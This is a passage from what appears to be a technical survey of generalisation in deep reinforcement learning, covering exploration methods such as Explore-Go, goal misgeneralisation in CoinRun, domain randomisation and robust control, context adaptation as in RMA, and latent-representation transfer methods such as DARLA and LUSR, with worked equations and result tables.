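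In practice, then, an agent should hedge or gather information when it is unsure. Their own algorithm trains several policies on different subsets of the training contexts and ties them to one combined policy. Where the subsets imply different actions, the combined policy spreads its probability over those actions. Zisselman and colleagues (2023) use a related idea. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as exploring during the test until the agent reaches a state where it is confident. The argument may also explain part of the benefit of an entropy bonus in CoinRun, since a less certain policy is less likely to repeat the same mistake until time runs out. But that experiment cannot separate hedging from other effects of more varied training data.

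### Reachable and unreachable test states

Exploration during training can also help. Once an agent has found the best route through a level, exploring that level further cannot raise its training return, but it may prepare the agent for a new level.

*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes reachable states from unreachable ones. A state is reachable if the agent can get to it from a training start by some sequence of actions. In Four Rooms, the agent walks to a goal on a small map of rooms connected by doorways, and it cannot move the doorways or the goal. A test that begins in a new position on a training map therefore starts from a reachable state, while a test on a map with new doorways starts from an unreachable one. Both tests can be in-distribution, because the same generator can produce them.

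Exploration helps with reachable tests because, by definition, every state in them could have occurred in training. A policy that acts optimally in all reachable states will therefore succeed, even if it is only a lookup table. Such a policy may still fail an unreachable test, which includes states that no amount of exploration could have produced.

The experiment used 40 training starts and two test sets of 40, one reachable and one unreachable. The agents learned with DQN for 500,000 steps and kept all their experience. Random exploration faded out over the first 50,000 steps in some runs and lasted much longer in others, up to the full 500,000. Longer exploration barely affected the training return but improved the results on both test sets. To find the source of the improvement, the experimenters froze the network up to its first fully connected layer and trained a new final layer only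 on data from near-optimal routes. The agent that had explored longer kept its advantage, which suggests that exploration had improved the latent representation.

### Explore-Go

*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on a tiny game in which the agent must reach the centre of a cross-shaped grid. Each of the four training contexts has its own background colour and starting arm. An agent that starts at the top, for example, always moves down against the same background. Colour therefore predicts the correct action perfectly along the best routes. A network can solve all four contexts by looking only at the colour, but it then has no useful response to a white background.

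If the agent wanders to the other arms before heading for the centre, it sees every position against every training colour, so position still predicts the action but colour no longer does. Wandering has the same effect as an augmentation that recolours the images, but nobody has to decide in advance that colour is irrelevant. In the experiment, PPO learned the four training contexts almost perfectly but did not reliably reach the centre on white. PPO with the extra exploration learned more slowly, but it reached a similar training score and did significantly better on white across 100 runs.

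Explore-Go builds this into each training episode:

1. Draw a number k at random between 0 and a maximum K.
2. For k steps, follow a separate exploration policy that ignores the game's rewards and seeks out new states.
3. Treat the state reached as the start of a new episode, and let the main agent play from there.
4. Train the main agent only on its own play in step 3, not on the exploration in step 2.

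The last step allows the method to work with algorithms such as PPO, which need data from the policy they are improving. For PPO, only the starting states change. However, the main agent learns from fewer of the steps it takes in the environment. There is no exploration phase at test time.

On Procgen, agents trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps, with K set to 200, then played 100 levels drawn from the full distribution. Explore-Go made no significant difference in 11 of the 16 games. With five runs per game, it appeared slightly worse than PPO in Chaser and Ninja and possibly better in Bigfish, Plunder and Starpilot. In those last three games, other objects move on their own, so the state changes a lot even if the agent hardly moves. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploration policy did not reach different enough states in the other games.

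The follow-up paper with Horsch leaves Procgen aside and examines a drawback of exploration. Many algorithms train the value of an action towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward received and the maximum is over actions a′ in the next state s′. If the agent has wandered into s′ once but never tried the best action there, its estimate of Q(s′, a′) is little more than a guess, and the target inherits the error. The extra states break false associations such as the one between colour and action, but wrong targets can create new ones.

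In Four Rooms, with 200 training contexts and 200 unreachable test contexts, adding some random transitions to a DQN agent's stored experience slightly improved its test performance but made its value estimates less accurate. Explore-Go improved both, because the main agent continues from each new starting state and learns what its preferred actions lead to. Another method, which keeps some copies of the agent exploring throughout training, covered more of the possible states and actions than Explore-Go but generalised worse and had larger value errors. Explore-Go also performed worse when its exploration steps were stored for training. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy. The method they compared with Explore-Go was only one component of a larger method by Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), so the comparison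 does not show that Explore-Go beats the complete version.

The benefit extended to a first-person maze in the game engine ViZDoom, where the agent trained with 4 possible goal positions and was tested with 14. In two simulated control tasks, the benefit was doubtful when the agent received the physical state directly. With camera images, it was clear in one task, turning an object with a finger. Most of these tasks consist of reaching a particular state, so the results are weaker evidence about games with other objectives.

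### Leaving the training distribution

An agent that handles new levels from the generator used in training may have learned something general about the game, or only something about that generator. To find out which, a researcher has to change what the generator produces.

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on six classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They varied physical quantities such as lengths, masses and forces to test both interpolation and extrapolation, and found that extrapolation was generally harder. They also compared two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two schemes meant to improve generalisation. EPOpt concentrates training on the sampled environments where the agent does worst, while RL² gives the agent a memory that lasts over several episodes, so that it can learn to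 identify its environment and adjust. Overall, the standard algorithms generalised better.

This result shows that a method's purpose is poor evidence of its effect, and that every comparison should include a plain algorithm trained on varied environments. It does not show that the ideas behind those schemes are wrong. A recurrent network with a longer memory is harder to train, and a scheme can do badly in a benchmark because its agent has not learned the basic task well.

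Changing the difficulty of game levels gives similar evidence. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues report that Justesen and colleagues (2018) trained agents on generated levels at one difficulty and tested them at others. The agents regularly overfitted to the training distribution, and their success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator had produced the training levels. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) moves agents from 500 CoinRun levels to harder ones. Its world model, a network that learns to predict and redraw what the agent sees, reproduced newly introduced enemies that other methods missed. An agent has to represent enemies to avoid them, but the redrawn images do not show whether it avoids them.

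The Atari study by Blüml and colleagues (2025), described earlier, compared the same agents before and after the games were altered. Those agents had trained on a single version of each game, so their drop in performance does not show how an agent trained on thousands of versions would cope.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun with the coin at the end of every level, as usual, and then placed it elsewhere. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agents' skills carried over to the new levels but they pursued the wrong goal. Training on more levels from the usual generator could not have prevented it, since the coin would still have been at the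 end of every level.

The reward had not changed, since touching the coin still earned the same amount. What had changed was the relation between the coin and the end of the level. Let π_coin be a policy that heads for the coin and π_end an equally skilful policy that heads for the far right. In every context c that the original generator can produce, the two places coincide, so

R(π_coin, M_c) = R(π_end, M_c).

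If the two policies earn equal returns in every context, their average returns are also equal over any set of contexts. Training therefore cannot favour π_coin, and testing on new levels from the same generator cannot distinguish the two policies, which would have the same generalisation gap. The agent in the table that solved 98.3 per cent of new levels after unlimited practice could have been following either policy.

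This failure is harder to detect than the overfitting in the first CoinRun experiments. Testing on a new level exposes an agent that has memorised 100 levels, but it doesn't expose one that has learned to run to the right unless somebody moves the coin away from the end of the level. To think of that test, they would have to suspect that the agent might confuse the two. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random position in a small share of the levels, and these agents missed it less often.

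## Can broader training make the new domain a familiar one?

Langosco and colleagues made the test levels more familiar to their agents by moving the coin in a few training levels. Domain randomisation extends this idea to the rest of the simulator. Engineers vary the simulator's settings during training, hoping that the target domain will resemble one of the variants.

### From settings to a policy

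The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Choose which simulator parameters to vary, such as friction, mass, sensor noise or lighting.
2. Give each parameter a range and a probability distribution over that range.
3. At the start of each episode, draw a value for every parameter and run the simulator with those values.
4. Train the policy to maximise its average return over all the simulators drawn in this way.

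*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the simulator then represents a family of decision problems. The objective is the average return over a contextual Markov decision process, and an engineer chooses the distribution of contexts.

In the driving example, training covered frictions from 0.5 to 1.0, so an icy road with a friction of 0.1 was out of distribution. If the engineer extends the range down to 0.05, the agent could meet the same road in training. The problem then becomes in-distribution generalisation, provided that ice differs from asphalt only in ways the simulator varies.

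None of this requires data from the target domain, unless engineers use that data to set the ranges. *A Distributional Treatment of Real2Sim2Real for Object-Centric Agent Adaptation* (2025), for example, starts with a wide uniform distribution over simulator parameters and uses observations from the real system to compute a narrower one for training. This is domain adaptation, even though the policy trains only in simulation.

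The same procedure works for images and for physics. *ADEPT* (2026), which trains robots for dexterous manipulation, multiplies the stiffness and damping of the robot's joints by factors between 0.5 and 2. It also gives the robot's parts a random colour and roughness in each camera frame.

### The average and the worst case

Domain randomisation maximises an average, so a policy can do badly in a few contexts if it does well in the others. Robust reinforcement learning instead looks for the policy with the best return in its worst context:

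max_π min_c R(π, M_c).

Suppose a car can drive fast or cautiously, and 10 per cent of the training roads are icy.

| Policy | Return on dry roads | Return on icy roads | Average return | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | −60 | −200 | −74 | −200 |
| Cautious | −80 | −100 | −82 | −100 |

The robust objective produces the cautious policy. Domain randomisation produces the fast policy if fewer than one in six training roads are icy, and the cautious one if more are. When half are icy, for example, the fast policy averages −130 and the cautious one −90. An engineer often sets the share of icy roads without knowing how common ice is in the target domain, and may add more to be safe. If the target is dry, the car will then be needlessly slow.

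The robust objective does not weight contexts by how common they are, so a single extreme road can determine the whole policy. Finding the worst context can also be hard when many parameters vary. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) describes one approach, robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a second agent learns to disturb the first.

Theory gives some support to the average. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) studies systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, where a designer estimates the dynamics from N samples. With a suitable distribution over the remaining uncertainty, domain randomisation approaches the best possible controller at the optimal rate as N grows. The paper's bound for robust control also shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but is looser. The paper conjectures that robust control's caution makes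 this gap unavoidable, but an upper bound alone cannot prove that. The result is hard to extend to deep reinforcement learning on robots. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known bounds on how much performance a randomised policy loses outside the simulator require a finite set of actions, whereas a motor can apply any force within its limits.

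### Working out the context on the move

A car that drove fast on dry roads and cautiously on icy ones would average −64 in the example above, with a worst return of −100. It would beat the fast policy's average and match the cautious policy's worst case, but it would need information about the road type.

*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) shows that if two contexts never share a best policy, no policy that sees only the state can be optimal in both. The paper also measures the drop in performance on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. One agent trained on 64 pole lengths without being told the length, and a separate specialist trained on each length. The general agent finished about 40 per cent fewer episodes than the specialists.

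A robot can rarely measure friction directly, but its recent experience contains evidence of it, such as how much a car slows when it brakes. In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used this kind of evidence to control a four-legged robot. RMA has two training phases, both in simulation.

In the first phase, the policy trains with privileged information, which a real robot would not have. This consists of 17 numbers: the size and position of the load (three numbers), the strength of each of 12 motors, the friction, and the local height of the terrain. An encoder compresses them into a code z of eight numbers. The policy takes z, the robot's state and its previous action, and outputs a target position for each of 12 joints. PPO trains the encoder and policy together, so z comes to hold whatever helps the robot choose its actions.

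In the second phase, another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, or half a second of walking. The simulator supplies the correct z, so this is ordinary supervised learning that minimises

‖ẑ − z‖²,

where ẑ is the module's estimate. During this phase the simulated robot walks using ẑ, which is poor at first. If it walked using the correct z, the module would see mostly smooth walking and would be unprepared for the stumbles that its own errors cause.

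On the real robot, the module updates ẑ ten times a second and the policy acts a hundred times a second. Training uses no data from the real ground, and the networks' weights stay fixed as the robot walks. The robot adapts only because ẑ changes, so this counts as zero-shot transfer even under the strict definition of Kirk and colleagues.

Kumar and colleagues first compared several methods in simulation, with three trained policies per method and 1,000 episodes per policy.

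| Method | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Policy with the correct z | 76.2 |
| RMA | 73.5 |
| Domain randomisation without z | 62.4 |
| Policy with estimates of the original parameters | 56.5 |
| RMA without its adaptation module | 52.1 |

RMA closed about four fifths of the gap between plain domain randomisation and a policy given the correct code. Estimating the original parameters worked worse than estimating nothing. One likely reason is that different parameters can have the same effect. A robot that sags may have a heavy load or weak motors, and half a second of walking may not reveal which. The right response could be similar in both cases.

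The test was only partly out of distribution. Friction went up to 6.0, compared with 4.5 in training, and the load went up to 7 kilograms, compared with 6. The conditions also changed about once a second during an episode, compared with once every two and a half seconds in training. These faster changes favour methods that adapt quickly.

Tests on the real robot went further beyond the training conditions. The robot weighs 12 kilograms and could carry another 12, twice the heaviest load in training. It crossed oily plastic in 90 per cent of runs and walked down the steps on a hiking trail in 70 per cent, although the simulator had no stairs. Without the adaptation module, it rarely fell under loads above 8 kilograms but did not move forward. The tests had few trials, generally five for each indoor task, so a success rate of 80 per cent there means four successes.

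*LocoFormer* (2025) applies the same idea to a bigger change, a new robot body. It trains one policy on many computer-generated robots and gives it a much longer memory than the few hundred milliseconds most walking controllers use. The policy can adapt to an unfamiliar robot within seconds and improve further over several trials.

### Does showing the context help?

The evidence is mixed on whether giving the policy the true context helps at least as much as having it infer the context. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* compares four kinds of agent on four simulated tasks. One trains across all contexts without being told which one it is in, and another receives the true context as an extra input. The other two use an encoder to infer a code for the context from recent transitions. One of these trains its encoder to predict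 the next state, and the other trains it through the policy's objective, as in the first phase of RMA. The table gives the area under the reward curve during training, averaged over ten runs. Higher is better, but the scales differ between tasks.

| Task and varied quantity | Hidden | Shown | Inferred by prediction | Inferred through the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, time step | 287,170 | 283,847 | 285,018 | 285,528 |
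| Pendulum, length | −115,649 | −80,745 | −108,771 | −78,892 |
| MountainCar, engine power | 1,722 | 1,104,599 | 103,512 | 510,677 |
| Ant, torso mass | 57,552 | −20,673 | 53,651 | 62,282 |

Showing agents the context helped a great deal in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Some contexts had negative engine power, which presumably makes the same command push the car the other way. A policy that cannot tell whether the controls are reversed is unlikely to succeed. In CartPole, all four agents did about equally well. In Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, showing the context hurt performance. The network may have had trouble using the input because the mass was a raw number between 25 and 75, placed among much smaller joint readings.

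On the evaluation contexts, which included values far outside the training range, inference through the policy's objective scored higher than inference by prediction in three of the four tasks. In MountainCar it scored much lower, 0.09 against 0.59, on a normalised scale where 0 is the score of a random agent and 1 that of an agent trained on the standard setting.

Benjamins and colleagues had found no meaningful average benefit from showing the agent the pendulum's length in Pendulum, but their longest pendulum was only 2.2 times as long as their shortest. In the comparison above, the longest training pendulum was more than 20 times as long as the shortest. The best actions presumably differ more across this wider range, which would make knowing the length more useful. In a walking task with varying viscosity, Benjamins and colleagues did find a clear benefit, especially when they showed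 the agent only the viscosity and not the quantities that stayed constant.

Sometimes the state already reveals the context. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measure how much knowing the context θ would improve a prediction of the next state s′:

I(θ; s′ | s, a).

This is the information that the context θ adds about s′ when the predictor already has the state s and action a. In one gridworld, a hidden wind pushes the agent. Averaged evenly over positions and winds, knowing the wind added 0.871 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). At the positions the agent visited, it added only 0.077, because the agent's position was already evidence of the wind. An agent in the left-hand corner, for example, has probably been in a wind blowing left. Moving the agent to a random position every two steps removed this evidence, and knowing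 the wind then added 0.723 nats. In another gridworld, where actions sometimes fail, the context added little at any position because its effects were small. All these agents acted at random, and the experiments measured prediction, not return. Still, the results suggest that when an agent fails to benefit from context, the benchmark is sometimes the reason.

*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence from a physical robot. It compares ordinary domain randomisation with policies that also use a context estimator, on a pendulum task and a task in which a robot arm pushes a box to a chosen place. The estimator was trained in one of three ways, which were to match the simulator's true parameters, to predict the next state, or to optimise the policy's objective. Policies with an estimator outperformed ordinary domain randomisation in every setting,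 but the best way to train the estimator depended on the task.

How the context enters the policy may also matter. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes alternatives to supplying the context as an extra input, such as using a second network that produces some of the policy's weights from the context.

### Are wider ranges better?

Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, tested the effect of range directly. They trained PPO, SAC (which reuses stored experience) and TD-MPC2 (which plans with a learned model of the dynamics) on 18 simulated control tasks. They trained each algorithm without randomisation and with four increasingly wide ranges of mass, damping, motor strength, friction and limb length. For mass, the Narrow range was 0.85–1.15 times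 the normal value, the Broad range was 0.7–1.3 and the Extensive range was 0.5–1.8.

They then tested each policy, without further training or any data from the test environments, in 15 environments close to normal and 15 shifted ones. In the shifted environments, every quantity lay outside its Narrow range but inside its Broad range. A shifted mass, for example, was 0.7–0.85 or 1.15–1.3 times normal.

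Randomisation often helped, and it did not consistently favour any algorithm. Broad and Extensive training included the shifted environments but did not reliably beat narrower training on them. In a task where a robot finger spins an object, Narrow training did well under all three algorithms, although it never included a shifted environment.

This is less surprising given how rarely the shifted values occur together in training. If the five quantities vary independently, all five fall in their shifted ranges in only about 3 per cent of Broad training episodes and about 0.2 per cent of Extensive ones. Widening each range can therefore bring a combination within the training distribution while giving the agent almost no practice near it. Hamed and colleagues likewise point to less experience in each region and a harder learning problem.

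The study has two important limits: it trained and tested only in simulation, and its transfer results come from the best of each algorithm's training runs, so they may be better than a typical run would give. The study also found that PPO often produced a good policy sooner than SAC and TD-MPC2, despite needing more experience, because it ran 2,048 simulators in parallel while they used one each. This comparison therefore reflects how the algorithms are commonly used more than the algorithms themselves.

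Widening a range gradually can make it easier to learn. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) called its version of this automatic domain randomisation. It trained networks entirely in simulation, on environments that became steadily more difficult, then used them to control a human-like robot hand as it solved a real Rubik's cube. Policies with memory also seemed to adapt to their environment during a test, although they had no separate module like the one in RMA. *ADEPT* still uses this approach, and widens its ranges when the robot's success rate passes a threshold.

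### Calculating nearby contexts

Domain randomisation needs a simulator that can run in many contexts. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) presents a method that trains in a single context c₀ and approximates what would have happened in nearby ones. The method requires information about how the next state and the reward change when the context changes slightly.

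Suppose a car with locked wheels is sliding at 10 metres per second. In a tenth of a second it loses 0.98μ metres per second, so with μ = 0.8 it slows to 9.22. The derivative of the new speed with respect to μ is −0.98. For a road with μ = 0.7, the method adds −0.98 × (−0.1), or about 0.1, and gets 9.31 without simulating that road. In general, if f(s, a, c) is the next state in context c, the approximation is

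s̃′ = f(s, a, c₀) + ∂f/∂c · (c − c₀).

A similar correction to the reward gives r̃. The context-enhanced Bellman equation uses both in the usual equation for the value of an action:

Q(s, a, c) = r̃ + γ E[ Q(s̃′, a′, c) ],

where a′ is the policy's next action. In practice, the algorithm takes stored transitions from c₀, converts each one to a randomly chosen nearby context, and trains on the results. The policy receives the context as an input.

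Chapman and colleagues prove that if the dynamics and rewards are smooth enough and the discount factor is limited, the error in Q grows at most with the square of the distance from c₀, so halving the distance cuts the bound to a quarter. They found the predicted pattern in a gridworld where the agent sometimes slips near a cliff.

They also trained ten policies per method on several continuous control tasks. They mainly compared the calculated transitions with domain randomisation that could run the true simulator in nearby contexts. The two gave similar results in most contexts, and the calculated transitions did far better than ordinary training in the simplest task. The calculated transitions beat domain randomisation for some goals with a pendulum, but did worse for a simulated ant in some directions. Ordinary training beat both for a simulated cheetah told to run at high speeds.

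The method depends on smooth changes, but physical contact often causes abrupt ones. If a car brakes gently on dry asphalt, its wheels keep turning and slightly lower friction makes no difference, so the derivative is zero. On ice, the same brake pressure may lock the wheels, which that derivative would not predict. The practical version also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that the agent knows the context exactly.

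### What the simulator leaves out

The hardest error to prevent is leaving a parameter out of the randomisation. *HuMBLE* (2026) trains humanoid robots to imitate human movement and transfers the policies to real robots without further training. On a real Unitree G1, the ankles were too stiff. This had caused no trouble in simulation, but the real robot often stumbled when its foot landed at an unusual angle. The engineers added rough terrain to the randomisation, and introduced it only halfway through training so that the robot first learned the style of movement on flat ground. No data from the real robot entered the training, but the engineers added the rough terrain because they had seen it stumble.

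Varying everything can produce the over-cautious policies described above. *ZEST* (2026), which trains robots in athletic skills, randomises friction, pushes and sensor noise but changes the masses of the robot's parts only slightly. It warns that too much variation can make a policy either too conservative or too aggressive. For precise tasks, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important dynamics first, then randomising whatever remains uncertain. It adds that implausible combinations of parameters can teach a policy to ignore differences that matter.

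*Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) chooses commands that make a robot's movements as informative as possible about its physical parameters. When the target lies outside the randomised range, *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) uses a small batch of data from a real two-legged robot to learn a model of the robot's dynamics, then continues training the policy inside that model.

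Broad variation seems safer when it affects mainly what the robot sees. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. It varies the background, lighting, clutter, table height and camera position, and the real robot did best when all five were varied together. Changing the background or camera position in every frame, instead of once per episode, raised real-world success by about another 3 to 8 per cent. A new background leaves the correct action unchanged, and a higher table is at least visible in the image. One policy can therefore suit all these variants without the compromise that hidden changes in friction require.

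## How does a shared latent state representation let a policy transfer?

Domain randomisation trains a policy on many appearances so that it may cope with a new one. With a shared latent state representation, the encoder instead removes differences in appearance before they reach the policy. If an encoder f maps a sunny view and a rainy view of the same bend to the same latent vector z, the policy π(a | z) gets the same input in both kinds of weather and behaves identically, so it can be trained entirely in sunshine.

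This approach is appealing mostly because training an encoder takes less effort than training a policy. A policy may need millions of steps of trial and error with rewards, whereas an encoder can learn from images alone, and people can film a wet road without running an untrained agent on it. Aligning the two domains is difficult, however, because nobody has labelled which rainy image corresponds to which sunny one.

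### Variational autoencoders

Several of the methods start from the autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns from unlabelled images. The encoder produces a latent vector, and a decoder tries to redraw the image from it. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, made the code partly random. For each number in the code, their encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives

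z = μ + σε,

where ε is noise from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because the noise enters separately, the training algorithm can still calculate how a small change in μ or σ would alter the decoder's drawing.

For an image x, training minimises

L(x) = −E[ log p(x | z) ] + KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, which for a common type of decoder comes down to the squared difference between the original pixels and the redrawn ones. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image, q(z | x), is from the standard normal distribution p(z). For a single number in the code it equals

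½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A latent variable with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has a KL penalty of zero but carries no information about the image. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 has a penalty of about 3.8. Encoding a precise detail therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the penalty.

This loss does not depend on what an agent needs. Rain changes nearly every pixel of a street scene, so the decoder can hardly reconstruct the scene without information about the weather. An ordinary variational autoencoder trained on rainy and clear scenes will therefore probably encode the rain, but it may lose a distant cyclist who covers only a few pixels.

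### DARLA

The DARLA agent, which collected cans and avoided hats in coloured rooms, used a modified loss. Higgins and colleagues multiplied the divergence term by a constant β, usually larger than 1:

L(x) = reconstruction error + β · KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ).

At β = 30, the penalty on the number above rises from 3.8 to 114. The encoder must then keep much less information, and Higgins and colleagues argue that this favours an efficient code in which each number follows one independent factor, such as the colour of the room or the type of object. They call such a code disentangled. Their example is an agent that has seen oranges only in blue rooms and apples only in red ones. It might encode "orange in a blue room" as a single feature and then have no useful code for an orange in a red room.

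On the robot-arm task, the disentangled encoder used 8 of its 32 available numbers, while a comparison encoder with a lower β used all 32. The economy had a price. In the three-dimensional game, objects vanished from the decoder's drawings at the values of β needed to separate the factors. To get them back, Higgins and colleagues first trained another network, a denoising autoencoder, to restore corrupted images. They then compared the original image x and the redrawn image x̂ by the activity J(·) that each produced in an inner layer of that network, and so replaced the pixel error with

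‖ J(x̂) − J(x) ‖².

A missing hat changes few pixels, but it can change these features a good deal.

Higgins and colleagues report a median improvement of about 2.7 times over standard agents in the target domains, without training the policy there. They also trained versions with different values of β for the coloured rooms, and the more disentangled encoders tended to give better transfer, with a correlation of 0.6. Letting the encoder continue learning during policy training made transfer worse in every task with A3C, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. The same approach worked very well with DQN, and Higgins and colleagues did not explain the difference.

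Separating the factors does not remove any of them, however. Suppose a code has one number for the curve of the road and another for the weather, and the policy steers by

steering = w₁ · curve + w₂ · weather.

If the weather number is 0 throughout the source domain, w₂ never affects the steering, so training leaves it at its initial value, say 0.4. When the weather number becomes 1 in the target domain, the car steers by 0.4 on a straight road and drives off it, even though the encoder represents the scene correctly.

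DARLA's tests partly avoided this problem. The policy had collected balloons in both green and pink rooms before it was tested on cans in a pink room, and the robot arm trained with a new table colour and object colour in every episode. This variation encouraged the policy to ignore colour, which training in a single appearance would not do.

### Two codes for one image

Xing and colleagues remove the weather from the policy's input altogether. Their method, LUSR (latent unified state representation), splits the code into a domain-general part g, which should contain things like the shape of the road, and a domain-specific part d, which should contain things like its colour. The policy receives only g. For this to be enough, the dynamics and the reward must not depend on d:

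P(g′ | g, d, a) = P(g′ | g, a) and R(g, d, a) = R(g, a).

To learn the split, Xing and colleagues use a network from *Disentangling Factors of Variation with Cycle-Consistent Variational Auto-Encoders* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2018). Jha and colleagues wanted, for example, to separate the identity of a handwritten digit from its slant and thickness. Training their network requires only information about whether two images belong to the same class. In LUSR, the class is the domain, so each image needs only a label for the domain it came from.

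Take two frames from rainy drives. Frame 1 shows a left-hand bend, and frame 2 shows a straight road with a lorry ahead. Training on this pair, the forward cycle, goes as follows:

1. Encode frame 1 as (g₁, d₁) and frame 2 as (g₂, d₂).
2. Swap the domain codes.
3. Decode (g₁, d₂) and compare the drawing with frame 1.
4. Decode (g₂, d₁) and compare the drawing with frame 2.

If the encoder had put the bend into d₁ instead of g₁, the decoder would draw frame 1 without its bend, and the error would be large. Training therefore pushes the bend into g₁ and the lorry into g₂. The rain can stay in the domain codes, because d₁ and d₂ both contain it and swapping them changes nothing. In symbols, the loss is

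L_forward = −E[ log p(x | g, d\*) ] + KL( q(g | x) ‖ p(g) ),

where d\* is the domain code of another image from the same domain.

But the swap would do equally little harm if the rain were in g₁ and g₂. The encoder could put the entire picture into the general code, and the decoder could ignore the domain code. Jha and colleagues call this a degenerate solution and add a reverse cycle to prevent it. This time, training starts from a code:

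1. Draw a general code g at random from the standard normal distribution.
2. Combine it with d₁ from a rainy frame and with d₃ from a sunny frame.
3. Decode both combinations, which should give the same imaginary road in two kinds of weather.
4. Encode both drawings and compare their general codes.

The loss is the sum of the absolute differences between those two codes,

L_reverse = E ‖ Enc_g(Dec(g, d₁)) − Enc_g(Dec(g, d₃)) ‖₁,

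where Enc_g is the general part of the encoder's output. If the encoder writes the weather into the general code, the two codes differ and the loss rises. Jha and colleagues found it easier to make the two codes agree with each other than to make both return to the original g. The full objective is L_forward + L_reverse.

In theory, the decoder could still ignore the domain code completely, because the two drawings in the reverse cycle would then be identical and L_reverse would be zero. The divergence term discourages this by penalising information in g but not in d, which favours encoding the rain in d. In experiments with handwritten digits, game characters and three-dimensional objects, Jha and colleagues found that the combination avoided the degenerate solution.

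The two cycles also define "domain-specific" as whatever the images of one domain share and the images of another do not. If the rainy drives were on mountain roads and the sunny ones on motorways, bends would count as domain-specific along with the weather. But individual raindrops on the lens differ from frame to frame within the rainy domain, so a swapped domain code can't reproduce them, and the decoder needs the general code to redraw them.

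After training the encoder, Xing and colleagues freeze it, discard the decoder and the domain code, and train a policy on g in the source domain. In the target domain, the frozen encoder maps each image to g, which the unchanged policy takes as input.

### CarRacing

The first test was a simple racing game in which the agent drives a car around a track, using only the screen image. Xing and colleagues made six altered versions. Two have new colours, and two have new colours plus an added pattern, such as a red blob at a fixed position. They trained the encoder on 100,000 images from each of these four versions and from the original game. They left the other two versions out of training for both the encoder and the policy. One combines all the earlier changes, and the other has a background colour that appears nowhere else.

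PPO trained the policy for ten million steps in the original game. The comparison included DARLA with three values of β and an ordinary variational autoencoder. It also included CURL, which trains an encoder to recognise two crops of the same image as a pair, and CycleGAN, which redraws target frames in the style of the source. Each figure is an average over three trained models, with 100 episodes per model.

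| Method | Source | Colours 1 (seen) | Colours 2 (seen) | Pattern 1 (seen) | Pattern 2 (seen) | All changes (unseen) | New colour (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUSR | 805 | 804 | 807 | 803 | 782 | 679 | 801 |
| DARLA, β = 10 | 846 | 646 | 251 | −73 | −63 | −66 | 631 |
| DARLA, β = 30 | 851 | 835 | 819 | −61 | −73 | −73 | 807 |
| DARLA, β = 100 | 779 | 704 | 208 | 452 | 28 | 182 | 540 |
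| Ordinary autoencoder | 817 | 617 | 283 | 485 | 224 | 333 | 595 |
| CURL | 749 | 560 | −44 | −55 | −32 | −113 | −69 |
| CycleGAN | 709 | 708 | 704 | 714 | 712 | 715 | 672 |

LUSR lost at most 3 per cent of its source score in the four seen versions, which test unsupervised domain adaptation. The two unseen versions test domain generalisation. LUSR lost almost nothing in the one with the new background colour and 16 per cent in the one that combined all the changes. The encoder's training images had included every element of the combined version, though not together.

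Xing and colleagues write that LUSR has the best score in most target domains, but in their table it does so in only two of the six. DARLA with β = 30 did slightly better in all three versions that changed only colours, and CycleGAN did better on the combined changes. LUSR's advantage is that it didn't fail on any of the six targets. It averaged 779 over them, compared with 704 for CycleGAN and 376 for the best setting of DARLA. That setting is also hard to find in advance. On one colour change, DARLA scored 251, 819 and 208 with β at 10, 30 and 100, and choosing 30 for its target scores requires rewards from the target domain.

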